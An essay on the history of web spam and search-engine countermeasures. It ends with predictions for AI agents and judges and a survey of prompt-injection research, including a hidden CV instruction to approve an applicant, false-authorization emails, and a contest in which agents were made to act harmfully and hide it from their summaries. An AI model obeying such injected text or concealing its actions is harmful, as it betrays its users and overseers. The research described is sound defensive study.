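In October 2012 Google released the disavow tool, which lets a site owner upload a list of pages or whole domains. Google then treats their links to the site much as if they had the nofollow attribute. The tool mainly helps owners who regularly check their incoming links and can tell which ones look suspicious. The remedy was also slow, because Google ran Penguin only at intervals. A site that had disavowed its bad links could remain demoted until the next run, and almost two years passed between the versions of October 2014 and September 2016.

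The 2016 version of Penguin ran continuously as part of Google's main ranking system and discounted bad links instead of demoting the whole site. This removed the motive for using Penguin to sabotage other sites, but it also weakened deterrence. In the example, an owner whose bought links go unrecognized 30% of the time still makes a profit. Google kept the power to penalize sites manually for buying links.

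### Closing the payment accounts

One search engine's penalties don't affect spammers whose pages it misses or who find customers by email, but all spammers need to be paid. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, traced the businesses behind email spam from the advertisement to the delivery of the goods. Most of the email spammers worked for affiliate programs, which ran the online stores and typically paid a commission of 30–50% on each sale. Search spammers worked for similar programs.

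A sale required many services. In one purchase, an email advertised Viagra on a site whose domain came from a Russian registrar. A machine in China translated the domain name into a network address, a machine in Brazil served the store's pages, and another in Turkey took the payment details. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the tablets arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

To find out which of these services were hardest to replace, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They visited the sites and grouped stores with similar pages, identifying 45 affiliate programs and store brands that sold drugs, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software. They tried to make 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. Sellers' banks requested authorization for 76 of these, and the researchers identified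 13 banks from the card records. Three of the banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them.

Almost 40% of the advertised domains were also registered through one Russian registrar. But a spammer could get a new domain for less than a dollar, and hacked computers in Asia cost $5–10 per thousand. A new bank account, however, took days or weeks to get, and few banks knowingly accepted spammers as customers. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the banks that served spammers. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) doubted that closing three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

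Companies whose products the stores were counterfeiting soon put this to the test. A company could buy from a store to identify the store's payment account, then complain to Visa or MasterCard. The card network would pass the complaint to the seller's bank, which faced escalating fines unless it contested the complaint or stopped serving the seller (Krebs on Security, 2012). In November 2011 Microsoft started complaining systematically about sellers of pirated software, according to slides by Savage (2013).

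McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 25 drug programs and 15 software programs for about two years, completing 429 orders through 30 banks. They also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from a program that had lost an account, with or without a complaint. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

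| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

After a complaint, programs seldom stayed with the same bank, and moving was expensive even when it succeeded. Banks commonly withheld 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A program that lost its account could lose that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

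The complaints often put software sellers out of business. One program told its spammers in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian forum later wrote that all the software programs had closed. Some had in fact survived, but McCoy and colleagues also describe the trade as decimated. They attribute this to the persistence of the campaign, which covered every software program and went after each new account. The 38% in the table represents only six accounts, so the sellers' own messages are better evidence. A Latvian bank that several programs used also collapsed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons, and this may have contributed.

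The effect on drug sellers was much weaker. Their programs became unreachable after 13% of account closures caused by a complaint and 18% of closures with no known complaint, though there were too few cases to conclude much from the difference. The complaints were less comprehensive, and the business was larger and more profitable. Affiliates still said they were losing sales, and one wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm."

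Sellers also made accounts harder to trace. They blocked buyers who looked like investigators, and they telephoned customers or asked them for photo identification. These checks also lost them real sales. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through after a demand for identification. By 2016, payment companies serving counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to McCoy (2016).

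Other sellers exploited the rule that only the owner of a brand could complain. Two programs that sold software stopped offering the complaining company's products and kept selling other companies' software through the same banks. Some drug sellers replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent. Others disguised what they were selling. Close to 90% of the drug payments carried the correct category code in 2010, but by mid-2012 about 70% of recent ones were labeled as something else, such as cosmetics or groceries.

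McCoy and colleagues stopped measuring about nine months after the software complaints began, so they can show that income fell sharply but not how long it stayed low.

### Demotion, warning labels and seized domains

Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, directly studied action against spam in search results. Between November 2013 and July 2014 they searched Google daily for 16 categories of luxury and fashion goods, using 100 search terms for each, and examined the top 100 results. About 2.7 million of these results led to counterfeit stores through some 27,000 "doorway" sites, most of them hacked. In the five most affected categories, such results peaked at between 31% and 42% of the top 100.

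The spammers had also found a new form of cloaking. A doorway could send the same code to the crawler and the visitor, but when a browser ran it, a counterfeit store covered the whole screen. Comparing the downloaded pages would often miss this, so a search engine had to run the code and check what a person would see, which takes far more computing.

The researchers estimated sales by placing test orders at stores that numbered their orders consecutively. If two test orders a week apart were numbered 500 and 570, customers had started at most 69 orders in between. This method overstates sales, because some people give up before paying, but it should reveal large changes.

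Demotion seemed to work when it was severe. In December 2013 the largest campaign, which the researchers called KEY, lost most of its places in the top 100 results. Orders at its stores slowed, and the stores later stopped processing payments. The researchers could not tell whether Google had demoted it or the campaign had stopped promoting its sites. Another campaign had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014, but it still had hundreds lower down and its orders stayed high, so pushing it off the first page was evidently not enough.

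Google also labeled some results "This site may be hacked", but people could still click through. Only 2.5% of the results leading to counterfeit stores had the label, partly because Google usually applied it to a site's home page, while the spam was often on other pages. Labeling every page of those sites would have increased the number of labeled results by about half. Where the researchers could measure the delay, a doorway operated for 13 to 32 days on average before Google labeled it. Because so few results were labeled, the study can't show whether wider use of the warnings would reduce sales.

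Brand owners targeted the stores' domains instead. Two firms acting for them had obtained court orders against nearly 40,000 domains in about two years. But among the more than 7,000 stores in their search results, Wang and colleagues saw only 290 seizures, or about 4%. Those stores had typically been open for around two months before their domains were seized.

In one case, a seizure immediately reduced a store's orders. The campaign running the store pointed its doorways to a new domain within 24 hours, and orders at its other stores stayed steady. Of the 290 seized stores, 187 were replaced, after one or two weeks on average. A counterfeit Chanel store changed domains before a court order took effect, so the brand owner seized an address the store no longer used. A new domain cost a few dollars, while the legal process to seize one could cost 50 to 100 times as much.

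Seizures might have done more if brand owners had acted against all of a campaign's stores at the same time. Payments may have been a better target, because 16 purchases from counterfeit stores went through only three banks, two in China and one in Korea. But Wang and colleagues did not test what would happen if those banks closed the accounts.

### Four years of search poisoning

A few months of data can show whether a spam campaign recovers from a particular action against it, but judging whether the problem is improving takes longer. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, a 2011 study by Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, provided a starting point for that comparison. They searched for 218 drug-related phrases every day for nine months and found that about a third of the results came from more than 7,000 hacked sites that redirected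 visitors to pharmacies. Among the top ten results, a quarter redirected visitors and another 15% had previously done so, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Measuring Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011). Authorized pharmacies hardly appeared in the top ten.

*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) extended the same researchers' work to September 2013. It found that redirecting results rose from about 30% of the total in late 2010 to a peak of almost 60% two years later, after both Panda and Penguin and about a year after the payment complaints began. The complaints may have hurt individual drug sellers, but they had not made it unprofitable to hack sites to advertise drugs.

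The 60% figure applies only to drug searches. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the method changed during the study. Limits on Google's search interface forced the researchers to use fewer queries and collect fewer results for each, and from April 2012 they could detect more kinds of redirection.

The median time site owners took to remove an infection fell from around 30 days in 2010 to around 15 days by late 2013, but the number of infections rose considerably. If owners remove each infection twice as fast but attackers infect sites three times as often, the number of infected sites at any moment still grows by half. Faster cleaning could therefore shorten the time each hacked site earned money without reducing the total across all sites.

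Attackers may not have been under much pressure in the first place. For *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) infiltrated a network of hacked sites that promoted scams in search results. The network was fairly small, and its sites changed much less often than the machines in email spam networks, which suggested that defenders were doing little to disrupt it. Leontiadis and colleagues saw a possible weak point in the intermediate sites that passed visitors from hacked pages to stores. A few of these sites, mostly on a small number of networks, handled much of the traffic year after year.

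Closing bank accounts also works only against sellers that banks have a reason to reject. Liao (2016) examined spam pages on cloud hosting services, which the hosts had limited success in removing. Almost all the pages earned money through reputable affiliate programs, such as ClickBank. In the one campaign with a revenue estimate, each spammer made only about $400 a month, but a complaint about counterfeit goods would not have stopped those payments.

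## Since 2015: Fake reviews and affiliate pages that pass quality checks

Classifiers can learn to recognize the traces left by keyword stuffing and link farms, but a review by someone who never tried the product may leave none, because it can use the same words as a genuine review. As search engines got better at removing crude spam, they were left with more of this content that looks good and often breaks no rule.

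### What Google reports about SpamBrain

Google launched SpamBrain, a machine-learning system that identifies spam sites, in 2018. By the company's own figures, SpamBrain identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020 (Google, 2022), and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021 (Google, 2023). That is a roughly thirtyfold increase in two years, but the figures don't show how much of it came from better detection and how much from more spam. Both reports also include the figure "200 times", but the first compares 2021 with the start of Google's work against spam nearly two decades before, while the second compares 2022 with SpamBrain's first year.

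Google also says that more than 99% of visits from its results are free of spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 2021 Web Spam Report* (2022) notes that Google has given about the same figure since 2019. An average over all visits can hide a high spam rate in one type of search. If 2% of visits came from searches for product reviews, and 30% of those visits went to spam, that spam would account for only 0.6% of all visits. Google also decides what counts as spam, so a visit to a useless review that breaks none of its rules counts as spam-free.

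The reported declines are in cruder kinds of spam. In 2021, hacked spam sites fell by 70% and gibberish on hosting platforms by 75%. Google was still finding many bought links. Its December 2022 update detected 50 times as much link spam as its July 2021 update, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *SpamBrain Flexes In Google's 2022 Web Spam Report* (2023).

### A year of searches for product reviews

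Many review sites earn a commission when a reader clicks an affiliate link and buys the product. Fortune (2024) describes how lucrative this can be for a site that reaches the top of Google's results. The site earns its commission whether or not the product is good, and testing products costs money, so an owner may make more money by spending on SEO instead.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such pages are. The researchers took 7,392 product categories, from headphones to anvils, and searched for the "best" of each on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They collected the top 20 results in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages only by their words.

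Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of Google's results, 42% of Bing's and 41% of DuckDuckGo's, which closely resembled Bing's. The share was 18% on ChatNoir and 2.35% in a large sample of English web pages. Comparing the search engines with that sample exaggerates the problem, because most web pages aren't product reviews. The gap between Google and ChatNoir is also partly because Google was better at finding reviews, which made up 54% of its results and 39% of ChatNoir's.

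Pages near the top had more affiliate links on average, and their text was longer and more repetitive. The correlation between rank and the number of affiliate links was almost perfect (−0.99), but it was calculated from only 20 averages, one for each position. Individual pages varied so much that the number of links was a poor predictor of where a given page would rank. Bevendorff and colleagues treat repetitive vocabulary as a sign of low quality, which is reasonable but indirect, since a careful comparison of ten vacuum cleaners also repeats itself. Nobody checked whether readers who followed the advice bought worse products.

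The two lead authors also classified the sites that appeared most often. Of 45 such sites in Google's results, they considered only one an authentic review site. Another 14 were magazines or newspapers that reviewed products on the side, seven were "review farms" that produced shallow buying guides in bulk, and four were plain spam. Bing did worse, with 14 spam sites out of 62. The raters disagreed seven times over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and five times over whether it was a review farm or spam. If two researchers who have studied these pages closely disagreed on these cases, a classifier trained on human labels will have the same difficulty.

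Google made eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. After several of them, spam sites disappeared from the results and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetized pages fell. Affiliate pages then slowly recovered until the next update. Some of the spam sites had begun as apparently legitimate review sites and later switched to mass-produced pages, so a site's good record did not guarantee the quality of its later pages.

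The evidence on the question in the title is mixed. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, and Bing's most heavily monetized pages lost almost 70% of their affiliate links between February and August 2023. But vocabulary became more repetitive on all the engines. The study ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about the effect of cheap machine-written reviews.

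### How ranking changes what people write

A ranking system can make the web worse even without spam. Search engines generally follow the probability ranking principle, listing pages in order of how likely each is to be relevant to the query. For a fixed collection of pages, this gives users the best results under fairly mild conditions. But publishers rewrite their pages in response to the rankings, and Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that the principle can then give users worse results than another rule would.

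Suppose two publishers each write one page about bicycles. Of the people searching, 70% want to know how to choose a bicycle and 30% want to know how to repair one. Everyone reads only the first result. A page on the right subject is worth 1 to the reader, and a page covering both subjects is worth 0.9 because the reader has to skip half of it. Each publisher earns the total value its page gives its readers. If two pages are equally relevant, the search engine picks one at random.

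The table shows what a publisher can expect to earn. Under the "coin flip" rule, when someone asks about choosing, the engine picks at random between a page about choosing and a page about both.

| Publisher's page | Relevance ranking, rival writes about choosing | Coin flip, rival writes about choosing | Coin flip, rival covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Repair | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
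| Both | 0.27 | 0.585 | 0.45 |

Under relevance ranking, both publishers write only about choosing a bicycle, so people with a broken one find nothing and the average user gets 0.7. Under the coin flip, both publishers cover both subjects and every user gets 0.9. The engine improves the web by using a rule that can show a slightly less relevant page, though this never happens once both publishers have adapted. Like Frankel and Kartik's lower weight on manipulable data, the rule requires commitment. If one publisher went back to writing only about choosing, ranking that page first would be better for the next user, but it would encourage publishers to stop covering repairs again.

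In the model, relevance ranking is still the best rule if every page covers one subject and all publishers write equally well. The model assumes that the engine can identify relevant pages and that publishers gain only when readers do. An affiliate site that earns the same commission on a bad bicycle as on a good one doesn't fit the second assumption, so the model may understate the damage in product search.

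Real publishers don't know the ranking rule and must infer it from the results. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) studied how they do this through a competition among 52 students. Each student wrote texts of up to 150 words for three of 31 queries, usually against four others, and could revise them over eight rounds. High rankings earned course credit. After each round, the students saw how the engine had ranked all the texts for their queries, but not why.

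Students who had lost gradually made their texts more like the previous winners'. The texts converged even on features the students didn't know the engine was measuring, such as the balance between common and uncommon words. Raifer and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that if the engine ranks texts with some unknown amount of a feature highest, the last winner is the best available clue to that amount, and a loser can move toward it without knowing anything else. In rounds that produced a new winner, a program given only the changes in each text correctly labeled 87.8% of the previous losers' texts as winning or losing, compared with 75.3% for labeling every text a loser.

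This kind of imitation is legal and sometimes useful, since the winning text may be good. But Kurland and Tennenholtz warn in *Competitive Search* (2022) that page authors also copy the winner's faults. If a page with a false claim reaches the top, its competitors have a reason to repeat the claim. Imitation could also help explain why so many "best headphones" pages look alike, although a classroom contest can't establish how much of the web imitation accounts for.

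Later work has looked for ranking rules that discourage this. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) found that under relevance ranking publishers often keep revising their pages without settling, and proposed two families of rules under which they do settle. It also showed a possible trade-off between publishers' gains and users' gains. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) studied engines that deliberately return varied results, and found that publishers then copied past winners less. A near-duplicate of the top page is less useful to its publisher when the engine favors a different second result. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) compares ranking rules on both the variety of the pages and whether publishers settle. None of these rules has had a public test against professional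 SEO on a large commercial engine.

### Mass production and borrowed reputations

In March 2024 Google introduced rules against two practices that its older policies had covered poorly. One is scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to influence rankings rather than to help users. Google applies the rule "no matter how it's created", so a page can break it whether a person or an AI wrote it, and using AI isn't enough to make a page spam. Google therefore doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote a text, but it still has to judge whether the text is useful. In April 2024 the company said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, another figure that outsiders can't check.

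Site reputation abuse means publishing a third party's content on an established site mainly to take advantage of that site's ranking. One of Google's examples is a medical site that hosts an advertiser's page about the "best casinos". TrustRank had made links from trusted sites valuable, but a spammer who can put a whole page on a trusted site no longer needs a link from it. The host gets a share of the income, so unlike the owner of a hacked site, it has no reason to remove the page.

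The rule depends on motive, which makes it hard to apply. A newspaper may publish coupons from an outside company because readers want them, because they rank well, or both. Google allows coupons directly from merchants, but not coupons that an outside service supplies mainly to benefit from the newspaper's reputation. Google also considers it abuse when an established site expands into a new subject, using mostly freelancers, because the articles will rank better on that site. That description could fit some of the magazines that Bevendorff and colleagues found reviewing products on the side.

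Publishers complained that the rule cost them legitimate income. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, into whether Google was unfairly demoting news sites that carried commercial partners' content. Google could demote link farms without respectable owners objecting, but penalizing behavior that honest and dishonest sites share also affects national newspapers, which can go to a regulator.

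### The market for Amazon reviews

Amazon sellers have faked customer reviews, although these seem harder to fake than a site's own recommendations because they come from people who bought the product. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied the practice in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 of the products offered there. In a later count, about 23 such groups were active on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each.

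A seller would post a picture of the product and offer a full refund to anyone who bought it and left a five-star review. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, averaging around $6. The seller told the recruit which words to search for on Amazon and how to recognize the product in the results, instead of sending a link. The recruit then bought it normally, so Amazon marked the review as a "verified purchase". Sellers also encouraged long reviews with photos.

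The average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of weekly reviews nearly doubled. Sales rose from around 16 to 20 units a week, but sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused the whole increase. To separate these effects, the researchers used Amazon's unusually large purge of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who happened to recruit reviewers around then got little benefit from them, so the researchers compared their products with those promoted at other times. They estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%. Rank isn't proportional to sales, so this doesn't mean sales rose by 16%.

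After fake review campaigns on Amazon ended, the products' average ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days did especially badly, with one-star reviews making up more than a fifth of the total two months later. This is evidence against some economists' suggestion that fake reviews might be harmless if good new products used them, like advertising, to get noticed. Some customers who left one-star reviews may have been punishing an inflated rating rather than a bad product, but they had still expected something better.

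Amazon found many of the fake reviews and eventually deleted 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on similar products for which the researchers had seen no recruiting. But the median deleted review stayed up for 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. The products also kept their better positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped. Sellers had gained most of the benefit by the time Amazon deleted the reviews. Amazon could have removed some of that benefit by also lowering the products' search positions when it deleted the reviews, but the researchers saw no sign that it did.

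A later approach examines reviewers rather than reviews. Sellers who buy reviews draw on a fairly small pool of people, so their products share far more reviewers than chance would produce. In an interview with Nautilus, one of the researchers said this pattern identifies products with bought reviews with high accuracy. Better-written reviews don't hide the pattern. To avoid it, a seller would have to find reviewers who hadn't worked for others, which raises the cost of every review.

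Fake reviews were already illegal in the United States, but in August 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule that made it easier to fine the people behind them. Since October 2024 the rule has banned buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also bans paying for a review on condition that it is positive, which matters for the Facebook groups because their recruits were real people who had the products. Penalties could exceed $50,000 per violation when the rule took effect, so a seller caught buying 100 reviews could in principle owe over $5 million.

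How well the rule deters sellers depends on their chance of being caught. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it suspected of breaking the rule, which is few compared with the 1,500 products that a few research assistants had found in nine months. The FTC also has to identify sellers and collect penalties, which is harder when they are abroad. Amazon can act against a product without identifying the seller or collecting money.

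### Clicks and other user behavior

Search engines can also learn from what users do after a search. If people who search for a bicycle repair guide keep passing over the first result and choosing the third, the engine can move the third one up. Google publicly played down the role of clicks in its rankings for years, but in 2023 one of its executives testified in the US government's antitrust case that a system called Navboost uses about 13 months of past clicks to help choose results.

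Clicks are harder to manipulate on popular queries. If a query receives a million clicks a year, someone who wants to add 5% has to produce 50,000 that look like they came from different people. For a query with 200 clicks a year, ten are enough. A search engine can guard against this by giving clicks less weight on rare queries, but then it has to rely more on text and links, which are easier to change.

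Clicks can also mislead a search engine when nobody fakes them. People click before reading the page, so a click mostly measures how promising the title looks. They also trust the engine and tend to choose the first result, which can keep a poor page at the top. A long visit shows only that the reader stayed. Someone who reads a confident headphone review and buys the recommended pair may be counted as satisfied, but may not discover a problem with the headphones until weeks later.

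The Amazon recruits show that a seller can buy almost the whole sequence of user behavior. They searched, chose the product, paid for it and wrote a review, so a system that checked each step would have found a real customer. This cost sellers much more than posting comments on blogs, since they had to give away a product for every review, but it was still cheap enough for thousands of requests a day. Sellers couldn't buy the reactions of later customers, but those customers had to spend their own money before they could warn anyone else.

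## What the search record leads one to expect of AI agents and judges

The history of web spam suggests seven predictions about AI search engines, shopping agents, LLM judges and reward models. Any of them could be wrong, and for each there is a possible result that would count against it.

1. Features that are cheap to change lose their value once they decide what gets selected. Everyone who wants to be selected adds them, as site owners did with meta tags, so they stop distinguishing good pages from bad ones. A counterexample would be something anyone can add for free, such as the current year in a title, that still indicated quality years after sellers learned that AI systems favored it.
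2. Crude attacks fade on systems that someone maintains, while content close to ordinary marketing survives. An operator can filter out keyword stuffing without harming many honest pages, but a filter for sales talk would hit every shop. This would be wrong if stuffing kept working on the leading systems, or if operators learned to remove paid recommendations without losing honest ones.
3. Manipulators move to trusted sites that accept contributions from the public, because borrowing a reputation costs less than building one. The expectation fails if they mostly keep to their own sites and AI systems cite those just as often.
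4. Hidden content is easier to counter than visible persuasion, because the concealment is itself evidence. Site owners have few honest reasons to show a machine text that people can't see, whereas honest sellers also praise their products. The contrary result would be hidden text that went on working against maintained systems as well as open persuasion does.
5. Signals that are costly to fake hold up best, because faking them uses up the profit. The cost has to be high compared with the gain, which it wasn't for fake Amazon reviews. If verified purchases or independent tests became unreliable as fast as cheap signals, this would be wrong.
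6. Cutting off manipulators' income does more than removing their pages, because a bank account is harder to replace than a web page. Evidence against this would be a lasting fall in manipulation from removals alone, or agencies that carried on at the same scale after losing their payment accounts or clients.
7. Operators who keep changing a live system can contain manipulation, while a frozen target that attackers can query without limit gets beaten. Each change makes some of what attackers know out of date. A frozen judge that withstood long optimization would contradict this, and so would a steady rise in successful manipulation on a system that its operators kept updating.

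All seven predictions were made with hindsight. By December 2026 researchers had already published many experiments on AI systems, and anyone choosing among the lessons of web spam will tend to remember the ones that fit the results. A match is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a prediction made in 2022, and a failure is more informative.

The search record supports some of these claims better than others. No large commercial search engine ever stopped changing its rankings, so the claim about frozen targets rests mostly on reasoning. The claim about crude attacks is almost true by definition if "crude" means whatever filters catch, so a fair test has to specify beforehand which attacks count as crude.

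Expectation 6 is based on campaigns against sellers of counterfeit drugs and pirated software. *GEOHunter* found that 96% of its network's placements for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found that ordinary commerce made up no more than a fifth of it. A bank has no obvious reason to close a bicycle maker's account, so regulators would have to act against the agencies that sell the placements. A model in training has no bank account and doesn't need a trusted website, so expectations 3 and 6 don't apply to reward models.

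### What makes AI systems harder to protect

Stuffing a page with the word "airfare" could raise it in a search engine's results, but no wording could make the ranking program do anything except rank pages. Outside content can make a language model do other things, because the model receives that content and the developer's instructions as one text. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each applicant's CV. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

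Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Parameterized queries fixed it by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database never runs that text. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. Developers can mark outside content as data and train the model to give it less authority. This makes the model less likely to obey an injected instruction but can't rule it out.

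An attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. If the agent always believes such claims, attackers will make them, but if it never does, it will deny refunds that really were approved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude, in an argument they call informal, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

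They also wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version, for example, the clause claimed that company policy had already authorized the assistant to reply. Two filters designed to detect prompt injection could hardly distinguish the versions. They had little chance of doing well, because they received only the email, and whether the claim was false depended on what the user had asked for. More worryingly, an automated attacker that kept adjusting its false claims succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had fallen for fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks.

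The impossibility argument is about whether some attacks get through, not how many. Search engines also can't remove all spam without losing good pages, but people still find them useful. The argument also assumes that the agent can't check a claim before acting. An agent that can look up the refund in the company's records doesn't have to rely on the email.

With a search engine, a person also has to click the manipulated result and decide to buy. Suppose a manipulated page reaches the top results in 2% of searches, 5% of the people who see it click, and 2% of those buy. That is one sale per 50,000 searches. A shopping agent that bought the product whenever the page appeared would produce one sale per 50 searches. Agents with access to email or files can also do damage unrelated to shopping, and their users may not notice.

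In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep the agent from revealing this in its final response. In one scenario, participants had to use a marketing email to get an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

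The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. But they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

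Attackers on AI systems can also test their text before publishing it. Web spammers had no copy of Google, so they had to publish a page and wait to see where it ranked, and Google could penalize them in the meantime. Anyone can download an open-weight language model and privately test thousands of versions of a text on it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) warned that site owners might use a search engine's own language model, or a similar one, to reproduce the search engine's relevance ratings and adapt their pages to them.

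How much this helps depends on how closely the copy resembles the target. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44–81% of the time. Practicing on a weaker model is evidently poor preparation for attacking the strongest one, although plenty of businesses use weaker models. Attackers' tools are also improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that models were less resistant to attacks by stronger models. A model in training doesn't need a copy, because the real reward model scores everything it writes.

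### What makes them easier to protect

Older search engines matched words and counted links, whereas a language model can detect that a page about cheap flights is really selling something else. The best evidence on whether this stops ordinary web spam comes from *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* by Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026). They collected 1,000 spam pages that had reached Google's top 50 for some query, then ran the same queries on early versions of nine AI search engines.

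The AI search engines blocked 99.78% of the attacks. By the study's averages, about 157 of every 1,000 failed because the system didn't search the web, and another 828 failed because the search didn't return the spam page. The final answers cited about two of the spam pages in the remaining 15. Keyword stuffing never worked, and pages that mixed promotion into copied legitimate text did best, as expectation 2 would suggest.

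Most of this success had little to do with understanding the pages. The researchers had chosen pages that ranked well on Google for one exact query, so almost any change of search engine or wording would have dropped many of them from the results. When they entered the AI systems' rewritten queries into Google, 98% no longer brought up the spam page. ChatGPT avoided about three quarters of the attacks by not searching, in most cases because it mistook the query for a statement. The only good evidence that the models read for meaning comes from the last step, where they left out most of the spam they had retrieved, but few pages reached that step.

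Chen and colleagues also showed how spammers might adapt keyword stuffing, which had failed in its old form. They built test sites and filled some pages with guesses at how an AI system would rewrite the user's query. Four of the seven systems that could open the sites retrieved these pages more than twice as often as plain ones. The searches covered only the test sites, so the pages didn't have to compete with the rest of the web.

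A language model can also compare what several sources claim, which helps if the sources are independent. The network described in *GEOHunter* promoted a ranking of road-bike makers as "one king and four queens", with its client as the king. Baidu's AI assistant repeated the ranking in two of three runs. In one of those two, it cited two pages that shared a passage of 2,630 characters, so the second page added little evidence. Google's AI Overviews did better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the client's title to commercial promotion. An engine that counts sources has to work out which of them have a common origin. Investigators found fake Amazon reviews in a similar way, by looking at which products shared reviewers.

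Visible persuasion is harder to check. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that if a user asks for "the best and cheapest smartphones", a model is likely to recommend a site that claims to sell exactly that, even if the claim is false. Catching the false claim may require checking it, and often no independent source has compared the prices.

Finally, developers can retrain a model on the attacks they discover. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to find prompt injections and train its models to resist them. In a test on scenarios held out from training, each newer model was more resistant, and fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6. However, GPT-Red was the attacker in both training and the test, so a different attacker might do better.

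Other results are less consistent. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average, and attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

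Training a model to resist injected commands may not help it resist false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary but an email contained a false claim of authorization, the model sent a reply 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the version without that training.

### Whether experience with search spam still applies

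In its May 2026 guide to its AI search features, Google (2026) says that SEO practices "remain relevant and foundational". Google reasons that these features use its ordinary ranking systems to find pages, so spam that those systems remove never reaches the model. It tells site owners not to bother with special files for AI, cutting text into small pieces or seeking "inauthentic 'mentions'" on other sites. Google has a reason to discourage such tricks whether or not they work, so its advice isn't evidence that they fail.

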